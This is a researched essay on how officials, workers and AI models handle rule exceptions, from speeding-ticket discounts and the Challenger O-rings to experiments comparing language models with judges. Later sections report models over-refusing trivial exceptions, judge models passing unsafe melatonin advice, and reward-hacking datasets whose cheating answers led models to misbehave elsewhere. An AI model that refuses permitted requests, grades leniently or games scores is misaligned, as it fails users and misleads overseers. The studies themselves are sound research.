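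An insurer that used charged speeds to predict crashes would therefore attribute some of the danger of driving 18 over the limit to driving 9 over. It would also rate drivers who got no discount as faster than equally fast drivers who got one, and minority drivers are less likely to get one. Deleting race from the data would not solve this, because the county where the stop took place partly indicates the driver's race.

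Earlier leniency also shapes the records that later officials consult. Lipsky described juvenile courts in which the sentence depended heavily on the young person's record, which in turn depended on whether adults had thought earlier incidents worth writing up. Two teenagers who had done the same things could come before a judge with different records.

Suppose the patrol started recording radar speeds and trained a model to set the charge. The same tickets could produce a model that was too lenient or too strict, depending on how the developers defined the possible answers. If the model had to pick the most likely speed for the ticket, it would often pick 9, by far the most common entry, so it would discount far more drivers than the officers did. If it had to choose between "discount" and "full fine", it would usually choose the full fine, which about two-thirds of drivers get.

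Telling the model which officer made the stop would raise its agreement rate, because the officer's identity predicts a discount better than the place or the driver does, but a driver's fine should presumably not depend on who made the stop. Developers who only want to know how fast people drive could follow Goncalves and Mello and use the strict officers' tickets, which are a sound measure of speed. A model can't learn from those tickets when a driver ought to get a discount.

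### Discounts and road safety

Officers might be using their discretion well by saving the full fine for drivers who would slow down because of it. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this with 1.7 million tickets from 2007 to 2016. Drivers with higher fines went on to commit more offences because officers gave the higher fines to worse drivers. To account for this, they compared similar drivers who happened to meet a strict or a lenient officer on the same beat and shift.

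In this comparison, a fine about $125 higher cut a driver's chance of getting another traffic ticket in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. It also cut the chance of a crash by 0.2 to 0.3 points, although that estimate is less certain. The ticket figure does not include drivers who sped again without getting caught.

Next they estimated what would happen if no driver got a discount. About 34% of drivers in the data had one, and the full fine would have made them 2.3 percentage points less likely to reoffend on average. Across all drivers, the reoffending rate would have fallen by about 0.8 points, from 35.1% to 34.3%. That is a relative drop of 2.2%, or roughly 4,000 offences a year. The estimate leaves out any drivers who would slow down on hearing that the patrol had stopped giving discounts.

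About half of that improvement would come from higher fines. The other half would come from who received them, because officers had been giving breaks to the drivers most likely to respond to a full fine. The drivers they fined in full were more likely to reoffend, but the higher fine cut their reoffending by only about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not others, so the loss from higher discounts is better established than the loss from giving them to the wrong drivers.

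Goncalves and Mello think the best explanation for the discounts is that officers dislike traffic court. Officers have no financial stake in the fines, but if a driver contests a ticket, the officer is supposed to attend the hearing. About 26% of drivers ticketed by lenient officers contested the ticket, and getting the full fine raised a driver's chance of contesting by about 11 percentage points. This fits Lipsky's account and looks like convenient rule-bending.

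Avoiding court explains less well which drivers get the break. The economists found little sign that officers targeted discounts at the drivers most likely to go to court over a full fine. Officers seemed to keep full fines for the drivers they considered worst, which is closer to the stories Maynard-Moody and Musheno heard. Goncalves and Mello also reviewed studies that asked officers for their reasons. In one, which covered 151 traffic stops, no officer mentioned deterring future offences. Officers commonly said that the citizen should have known better or cited their own sense of justice.

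Whether a discount counts as a warranted exception depends partly on whether it is judged by the legislature's rule or the patrol's. The legislature tied fines to speed alone. Under the patrol's handbook, officers should take whatever action they think necessary to keep motorists safe and reduce crashes. By that standard, the discounts do harm on average. Goncalves and Mello estimate that each additional full fine avoids about $225 in crash injuries and costs $11 in court time and $12 in financial strain on the driver. They leave open whether the state might reasonably want the worst drivers to pay most, even if that made the roads somewhat less safe. The average harm also doesn't show that every discount was unwarranted, since some of these drivers may have been rushing to an emergency room.

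### Tolerated rule-breaking in factories

A patrol officer usually decides alone at the roadside, but in a factory leniency can become an informal norm, an unwritten standard that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. Alvin Gouldner described one in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, his 1954 study of an American gypsum mine and wallboard plant. Supervisors overlooked lateness, gave rule-breakers second chances and let workers take wallboard home for repairs. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern. The workers responded with goodwill, and when a new manager began to enforce the rules, they felt that he had broken an agreement. Their resentment later contributed to an unofficial strike.

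The local managers stood to gain from the indulgency, and a head office that understood the bargain might have endorsed some of it. A new manager with only the rulebook could not have known that the wallboard helped keep the men working willingly. A model trained on the supervisors' decisions would learn the indulgency but would have no way to detect whether the men's goodwill still justified letting them have the wallboard.

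The plant also had a no-smoking rule, which came from its fire insurers. Managers and workers ignored it except when an insurance inspector was due. A record of the plant would therefore have shown people obeying or ignoring the rule depending on which days it covered.

*Crime and Punishment in the Factory*, a 1963 study by Joseph Bensman and Israel Gerver, describes a more dangerous form of rule-bending in an aircraft factory. Workers assembling wings fastened plates with bolts and locking nuts. If the holes did not line up, a bolt would not go in straight. A worker could make it fit by using a tap, a hard steel screw that cuts new threads in the nut, but the nut then gripped the bolt less firmly and the finished joint hid the misalignment. The company treated using a tap as one of the worst offences against workmanship and could fire people for it. Even so, at least half of the workers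 who might need a tap owned one.

Experienced workers taught newcomers when to use the tool and how to hide it. Foremen had to meet production targets, so they tolerated careful use and scolded workers who carelessly got caught. Plant inspectors usually avoided looking, and the records showed only that the wing had passed inspection. Everyone in the factory benefited, but the people who would fly in the aircraft bore the risk.

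Supervisors approved of both taking wallboard and tapping nuts, though each broke company rules. The rule on taps, however, existed to keep wings attached to aircraft. Asking what a rule protects, and whether the workaround preserves that protection, distinguishes the two cases better than asking how many colleagues approve, because nearly all the colleagues in the aircraft factory approved of tapping.

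### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

People can also lose a safeguard without thinking they are breaking a rule. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected the rings to stay intact. After hot gas eroded a ring on an early flight, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and approved further flights.

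More flights returned with damaged rings, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. Engineers reported it openly in formal reviews, where managers approved it as an acceptable risk. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued that the cold would make the rings seal less well. Their managers overruled them, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

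Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, but that the group's idea of acceptable damage had shifted. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. People now often use the term for any shortcut that becomes a habit, such as the aircraft workers' use of taps. Those workers differed from the managers Vaughan studied because they knew the company forbade taps.

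Each approval in the shuttle programme's records came with an engineering argument, unlike those in the reimbursement database, which were marked only "approved". Many of these arguments relied on earlier approvals. A model trained on the records would have seen a series of experts giving careful reasons to fly. Written explanations make leniency easier to examine, but the people writing these had come to share the same mistaken assumption.

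### Workarounds on hospital wards

A hospital ward that uses a barcode system can have both good and bad workarounds. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medicine, and the computer checks that this patient should be getting this drug, in this dose, at this time. Ross Koppel and colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), shadowing nurses, interviewing staff and examining logs. They counted 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause.

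Many of the causes were mundane. Labels were smudged or torn, batteries ran down, the wireless signal dropped out, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some medicines had no barcode. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted.

Suppose a patient in pain needs a drug whose label will not scan. The nurse reads the label, checks the patient's name and date of birth, and overrides the alert. She has broken the scanning rule but still made sure the right patient gets the right drug, and the hospital would probably want her to do this. Her workaround handles a case the rule left out, because it was written as if the equipment would always work.

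Koppel and colleagues also found nurses scanning spare copies of patients' barcodes, which they had stuck to carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings. This saves a walk to the bedside or avoids waking a patient. But the computer then compares the medicine with the spare barcode, so it can't detect when a nurse is about to give the drug to the wrong person.

In the log, the careful nurse's override looks like a breach and the copied barcode looks like compliance. A model trained to detect unsafe practice from overrides would therefore learn to flag the careful nurse and pass the one who scanned the copy. Disciplining staff to reduce overrides might well lead more of them to use copied barcode stickers.

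The same workaround can be safe with one patient and unsafe with the next. If the nurse overrides the alert without checking the name, she removes the protection, but the log entry is the same as if she had checked. Koppel and colleagues could tell such cases apart when they observed them in person. They also traced many of the workarounds to badly designed equipment and to problems such as dead batteries, which retraining the nurses would not have fixed.

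### The missing reasons

If routines drive decisions as strongly as Lipsky believed, a few facts about a case should be enough to predict its outcome. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or required cash bail. The law gave magistrates discretion in these cases, so a lenient decision did not necessarily break any rule.

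The researchers modelled each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age, past warrants and type of charge. Many different trees can fit a magistrate's record about equally well, so the researchers collected all the trees that fit well instead of choosing one. They labelled a decision "unexplainable" if every one of these trees got it wrong. The share of unexplainable decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

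With those decisions set aside, trees at most five questions deep matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These figures somewhat overstate the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no tree could get right. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always refusing would have matched most of their decisions.

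The magistrates followed different rules from one another. A decision tree that fitted one magistrate did poorly on another's cases. On cases the researchers matched as similar, a magistrate repeated their own earlier decision about 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A model trained on the decisions of all 21 would learn a blend of their rules that may not describe any of them.

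A decision tree can also predict a decision well but give a badly misleading idea of the reason for it. Some magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold. After reading the case forms, the researchers concluded that the magistrates expected the immigration authorities to deal with these people, which made the bail decision matter less. The pattern alone would suggest that the magistrates saw an immigration hold as a point in the defendant's favour. A model that learned only the pattern might recommend release even where no other authority was going to act.

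Manchanda and colleagues checked the hearing records and forms for a sample of the unexplainable decisions and found an explanation for every one. Some came from data-entry errors or from charges in other counties. In others, the magistrate had mentioned a detail that was not entered in the database. Without the hearings, these decisions would have looked arbitrary, and a developer cleaning the data might have deleted them as noise, even though some may have been the kind of exception most important to include in a model's training data.

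Even a hearing record contains only the reason the magistrate gave. A magistrate who disliked a defendant is unlikely to have said so, and may not have been aware of it. The Florida economists could estimate how many drivers got a discount and which kinds of driver got one most often, but there is no hearing record to help explain why an officer wrote a ticket for 9 mph over the limit. The officer may have believed the driver's story about a sick child, or may have wanted to avoid going to court.

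## Experiments on how people and models judge rule violations

Field studies compare people who handled different cases, so some of the difference between two officials may come from the cases. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same case and vary only one detail or the question. They can also give the case to a language model and compare its answer with people's.

### Two ways to ask about a dog

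Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and a developer wants a model to screen photographs of tenants' dogs. The developer could ask people three questions about each photograph: whether the dog is large, whether it is badly groomed and whether it looks aggressive. An annotator's answer about whether a feature is present is a factual label. Code then marks any dog with at least one "yes" as a violation. Alternatively, the developer could show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. An annotator's answer about whether a stated rule has been broken is a judgement label. The rule mentions only the three features, so both methods should ban the same dogs.

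In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared asking people whether an item has the features a rule forbids with asking them whether it breaks the rule, and found that the two methods gave different results. They wrote a pet code, a dress code, a school meal policy and guidelines for an online forum, each with three forbidden features. For instance, a school meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, included a lot of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. They gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule, and 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada labelled them. Twenty people answered the factual questions about each item, and another twenty judged it against the rule.

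Under all four rules, the factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. Clear cases, such as a business suit that hardly anyone thinks breaks a dress code, lower these averages. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals that had divided the factual group.

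Accumulated labeling errors could produce part of this gap. If an annotator has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly ticking each feature, the chance of at least one wrong tick among three is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and under the code any tick counts as a violation. Someone who answers a single question about the rule has fewer chances to make a mistake. But the people who judged the rule also had to say which features were present, and for 11 of the 12 features they said "yes" less often than the factual group did. They seem to have applied a stricter standard for calling a dog aggressive when a ban depended on it.

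Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against judgement labels for new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Training on factual labels harmed performance as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. On the forum comments, switching a small language model to judgement labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by about 2%.

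A developer who distrusts past approvals might collect only facts and let software apply the rule. That would work for the expense office's $50 limit, because nobody disputes that $58 is more than $50. It works less well for a rule that uses a word like "aggressive", and the resulting model can judge more harshly than the people who supplied the facts would have.

### The benefit of the doubt

People who saw the rule also knew the setting, and a skirt that is too short for an office may be fine at a party. To test whether this explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the factual questions along with a description of the setting. This group's answers still differed from the judgement group's. It also made no significant difference whether the question asked about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the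 features.

The explanation the researchers find plausible is that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed a dog, but someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. Let *a* be the harm of wrongly finding a violation and *b* the harm of missing one. A person who wants to keep the expected harm low should report a violation only when its probability is above

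*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a wrongful ban and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for a ban is one-half. If a wrongful ban is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three-quarters. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog is aggressive would then tick "aggressive" on the factual form but still let the dog stay.

None of the checks tests this explanation directly. An experiment could do so by telling some annotators that a violation means eviction and others that it means a polite letter. The checks also can't show whether the leniency was good judgement or softness, because the rules were fictional and had no author to consult. The leniency doesn't look much like the Friday approvals in the expense office, because no tenant was there to argue and people took longer to judge the rule than to answer the factual questions, although they also had more to read. When a rule uses a word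 as vague as "large", some of the apparent leniency may only be a narrower reading of that word.

Whether a rule's author would want close cases given the benefit of the doubt depends on the rule. A landlord who cares mostly about tidy hallways might welcome it, but one whose last tenant was bitten by a dog might want every close call decided against allowing the dog. The meal policy left out allergens because judging them takes specialist knowledge, but a school that bans nuts would presumably prefer the harsher model.

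Balagopalan and colleagues recommend training models on judgement labels, gathering those labels under conditions that limit bias, and telling users which question the annotators answered. They treat a model as wrong when it differs from the people who judged the rule. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to stand in for those people, but using it means assuming that the model should learn their leniency.

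### A war-crimes appeal

Experienced judges also depart from the law, and in 2016 the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed an experiment to find out why. They gave 31 US federal judges the papers for an appeal based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior commander of aiding and abetting war crimes by supplying the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

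Some judges received an earlier ruling that it did not, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it did. The researchers also varied the commander. In one version he was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His behaviour after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

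The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant commander. The choice of earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students, who followed the earlier ruling and were not swayed by the commander's character.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. It behaved like the students. When the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the commander was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the earlier ruling shifted GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by about 22 percentage points. The commander's character shifted it by about 6, too little to distinguish from chance.

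No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. Posner and Saran cite this as one reason not to fine-tune a model on judicial opinions, since the model would not learn from the text to consider sympathy. The model might still learn to link certain facts with certain outcomes.

### Prompting a model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to match the judges. In one, they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three of the four versions and 17 in the other, so its prediction hardly changed with either the law or the commander.

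Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the commander was, because real judges often do. GPT-4o mentioned his reconciliation work but wrote that it did not excuse his crimes. Its decisions moved slightly closer to the judges' on average, but only because the earlier ruling no longer had a clear effect on what it decided.

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 essay *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the case of starving cavers who ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the commander's conviction, but when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. One of the philosophies was legal realism, which emphasises that morality and policy influence judges as well as legal rules. In that role, GPT-4o gave policy arguments for the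 result it had already been reaching.

The commander's character made a clear difference only when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess the trial court's decision. They say this brought the model closer to the human judges. But by their own description, the model was more likely to endorse the sympathetic commander's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

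They suspect that GPT-4o learned what they call the official story of judging from its training texts. Judicial opinions and textbooks give the law as the reason for a decision, even when other things may have influenced it. If so, a model can know that sympathy sometimes sways judges without having learned how sympathy changes their decisions.

In 12 of 14 further runs with various models and settings, the decisions were again closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy did affect the decisions in some of the runs with newer models that could read all the documents in full. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o, which read shortened versions of the longest documents, may have missed the subtle cues about the commander. That seems doubtful, because the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

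### A car crash and a damages cap

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran next used a case about an ordinary car crash. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given this case to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would have received all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

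Some of them had to decide as a court in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others decided as a court in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend seemed more deserving.

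The judges applied the correct law 52% of the time, or 61% if each of the eight versions of the case counts equally. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times, and it applied the correct law every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Older models did worse. GPT-4o was correct in 90% of its runs and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. The most advanced models in the study were the strictest, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025 and later models may behave differently.

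Sympathy for one of the friends had no statistically significant effect on the judges this time, but the cap may have. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's firm rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran think that the judges may have considered it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that the looser standard gave them the discretion to avoid doing so.

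They also doubt that every departure was an error. Under South Dakota's standard, courts must consider where the injury happened as well as where the people lived. One judge chose Kansas law for two friends from Nebraska because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. That choice cut the woman's award, so dislike of the cap can't explain it. If the standard allows such a choice, then some of the decisions counted as mistakes in the 52% were lawful.

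Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. When the accident was in Kansas, only a third of the judges applied the cap if the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, but all of them did if the driver was. This suggests that sympathy influenced the judges, but each version went to only a handful of them, and the pattern across the whole experiment was too weak to rule out chance.

### Law or justice

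Legal rules and fairness can also conflict directly, as with the stranded technician's $64 dinner. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports six experiments on such conflicts. The experiments used short written cases to compare three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

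People tended to balance law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Mentioning sympathy for a party, or asking the models to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Similar prompts had failed to produce a sympathy effect in GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal.

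Deciding whether an exception is warranted requires considering both the policy and fairness. If a developer tells a model only to apply the expense policy, it may refuse the technician's claim. It may pay for the grieving salesman's steak if the developer tells it only to be fair.

Experiments on contracts found a similar gap. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, reports that people sometimes gave up a contractual right or shared the other side's losses when that side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. If a business used such a model to handle late payments, the model might enforce terms that managers would have waived to keep a customer.

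### Whether the judges were wrong

One reading of these experiments is that the judges made mistakes. Three of the 31 judges in the war-crimes appeal entered a decision that contradicted their own written reasons, and some judges in the car-crash case apparently misread where the injured woman lived. Both groups were under time pressure, which may excuse these errors, but it is a weaker excuse for being swayed by sympathy. A defendant's remorse might matter to his sentence, but it is difficult to see why apologising afterwards should make him less guilty of having helped an army commit atrocities. He could argue that his remorse suggests he never intended the crimes, but none of the judges gave that reason.

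On the other reading, the judges were using a power that the legal system needs. Some departures from a rule are equity in Aristotle's sense, because the lawmakers would have made the same exception. Judges may also depart from a rule that works as intended because they think it unjust. The damages cap seems to be a case of the second kind, since Kansas legislators passed it to limit awards like this one and probably would not have endorsed an exception. But the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, because it infringed the right to a jury trial. A model trained before then to apply the cap faithfully would have been following a law that the court later rejected.

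Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students counts against the idea that it is the better judge. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked an audience in Chicago in April 2026, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The argument is weaker than it sounds because law students may still be good at reading a precedent, even though they lack experience of witnesses, procedure and the effects of a ruling. In one experiment, students followed the law more closely than judges did, but that does not show that following it was a mistake.

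The choice of benchmark can determine how well a model appears to judge. Posner and Saran scored decisions in the car-crash case by whether they followed the law, and GPT-5 got a perfect score. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the judges' average sentence, since nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. Averaging cancels out individual judges' quirks, but it keeps any leniency or harshness that most of them share.

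Katz proposes judging such systems on consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness as well as accuracy. GPT-5's results in the car-crash case would score very well on consistency. Sensitivity is harder to judge from that case, because every detail Klerman and Spamann varied was either legally decisive or legally irrelevant. A fair test of exceptions would also need cases where the rule's author has said that an unusual detail should change the answer.

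### Leniency in AI graders

Language models seem stricter than people in these experiments, but each model had to apply only a few legal rules to one dispute. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that judge models become more lenient when they have many rules to apply. Judge models are language models that developers use to decide whether an AI system's answers break a set of rules. Their verdicts can serve as test scores or as rewards in training.

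The researchers simplified OpenAI's Model Spec into 57 rules and collected 500 exchanges between users and AI systems. Six judge models checked each exchange against each rule separately and then against all 57 rules at once. The judges included two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (introduced in October 2026).

In one exchange, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI system replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but it reported no major violations and passed the answer when it was given that rule along with the other 56.

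This was typical. Depending on the judge model, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when they appeared in the full set, and the rate was almost always lower. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be warm", but all six judge models also found fewer violations of a safety rule that forbids an AI system from pursuing goals other than those it was given.

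Liao and colleagues treated breaking any one rule as breaking the whole set, so they counted a verdict on the set as inconsistent if it disagreed with the separate verdicts. The share of inconsistent verdicts rose from roughly 10% to 30% with two rules to 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase may come from accumulated errors, as with the three questions about each dog. If a judge model wrongly reports a violation of each rule 2% of the time, it will report at least one false violation in 68% of exchanges when it checks 57 rules separately. This accumulation doesn't affect the lower violation rates for individual rules, so they are better evidence of leniency.

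A lenient verdict on the full set of rules may sometimes be right. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a long answer that breaks a rule about being concise may be what another rule about being thorough requires. It is harder to see which other rule would excuse the advice about melatonin, so in that case the judge model seems more likely to have read the rules carelessly than to have reconciled two of them.

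Requiring the judge models to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two. The inconsistency arose because the models judged each rule differently when the other rules were present, though they combined their own verdicts almost perfectly. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues rewarded one judge model for overall verdicts that matched its separate ones, its inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state which took priority also helped, without any change to the model.

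These remedies make the verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Liao and colleagues trained the overall verdicts to match the separate ones, but they say the reverse would be equally valid and that developers should make the choice openly. The choice affects any model that learns from the scores. Rewards based on the separate verdicts would discourage the answer about melatonin, but rewards based on the overall verdict would not.

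## Experiments that train models on exceptions and small violations

In the experiments on judging, researchers mostly tested models as their developers had released them. A company that finds a model too strict can train it on people's decisions, including their exceptions. Some researchers have tried this, and their models became much more flexible. Others have trained models on small acts of cheating to see what else the models learn.

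### A cent over the limit

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten short scenarios, each with a simple policy and a case that breaks it, in six levels of severity. In one, a shopper is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the store costs more, from $25 at the most severe level to $10.01 at the least. The other scenarios included shirt returns, bank loans, late essays, pizza deliveries and food stamps.

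In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios online and explained their answers. Each person saw each scenario at one randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions. The researchers gave the same versions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

People's answers depended on how far the rule was broken. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% would buy it. Most people (59.6%) would send a pizza a hundredth of a mile beyond the ten-mile delivery area, but 90.6% refused to send one 15 miles beyond it. When a family's income was one dollar over the limit for immediate food stamps, 79.1% would still give them out.

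The models refused nearly every exception, large or small. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, did so in 48. When a customer's shirt had arrived torn, 72.7% of people would accept the return, but OpenAI's o1 refused because the shirt was not in its original condition.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

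### Training on answers and explanations

Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. It also refused when they told it to use virtue ethics, citing trustworthiness.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured the gap between a model and people as the average absolute difference between the model's and people's refusal rates across versions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this gap for GPT-4o-mini only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

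Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained some models on people's yes-or-no answers alone and others on the answers followed by people's explanations. They trained a separate model for each scenario. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
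| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The researchers emphasise the value of explanations, which fits the earlier point that a bare label does not show why someone approved. But only GPT-4o's results support this, as Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected many of the training sets, leaving four scenarios in the yes-or-no result and five in the result with explanations. Still, GPT-4o did better after training on 50 explained answers per scenario than on 303 unexplained ones.

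With about 50 people per version, the measured human rate would be off by around five points on average through chance alone, so no model could have brought the gap to zero.

A model could also move closer to people's refusal rates just by refusing less often, without learning which breaches people consider minor. To check, the researchers shuffled the six levels into every possible order and compared the models' refusal rates with people's each time. The correct order gave the closest match, so the models had learned something about severity.

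That sensitivity partly depends on randomness in the models' answers. When the researchers turned the randomness off, the fine-tuned models generally gave the same answer to a given version every time. A company that turns it off so that identical claims get identical decisions would therefore see the jump from mostly lenient to always lenient described earlier.

### Exceptions in new settings

The researchers also tested each explanation-trained model on the nine scenarios it had not seen. GPT-4o's gap was 23.6 points, compared with 42.6 without training. A model trained on explanations about flour moved closer to people's views on loans and late essays.

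Gemini's gap was 15.8 points on new scenarios, oddly smaller than the 21.9 points on the scenarios it was trained on. Averaging may explain this. If the researchers pooled the answers of several models before comparing them with people's, errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

The experiments used lay opinion as the target throughout. Nobody asked the friend, the professor or the pizza chain whether they would endorse the exceptions, so the gap measures agreement with the participants, not whether the exceptions were warranted. Some probably were, since a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake would hardly give up the cake over a cent, and a shop presumably insists on a shirt's original condition to avoid paying for damage that customers cause.

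Other exceptions look more doubtful. In the late-essay scenario, the professor had told the class several times that there would be no exceptions. In the pizza scenario, the customer promises to tip the driver well, which may please the driver but doesn't help a chain that wants to keep deliveries fast. The participants also weren't paying for the pizza or the food stamps, so generosity cost them nothing. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues point out that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople, and that strictness may be better when an exception has legal consequences or affects many other people.

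One fine-tuned model justified buying the flour with "It's only a penny more." The expense reviewer could have said much the same about the account manager's $58 dinner. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model to apply that excuse to a new policy as readily as a good reason, such as the shirt having arrived torn. This is an inference, because the experiment did not separate excuses from good reasons. A direct test would train one model on exceptions that a rule's author had approved and another on exceptions the author had rejected, then compare them on a new policy.

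### Gaming a harmless test

If training a model to be flexible about flour can make it flexible about loans, training it on minor misconduct might make it misbehave in more serious matters. Mia Taylor and colleagues built the School of Reward Hacks dataset in 2025 to test this. Each task is a request for a piece of writing or code, along with a description of how the answer will be scored, and the scoring method is easy to exploit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". A model can get top marks by cramming in such phrases, however bad the note is. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

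*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes the dataset as having two answers to each task, one honest and one that games the score. Researchers can therefore train one model on the cheating answers and another on the honest ones. Taylor and colleagues reported that models trained on the cheating answers also behaved badly in unrelated situations, even though the training tasks were harmless.

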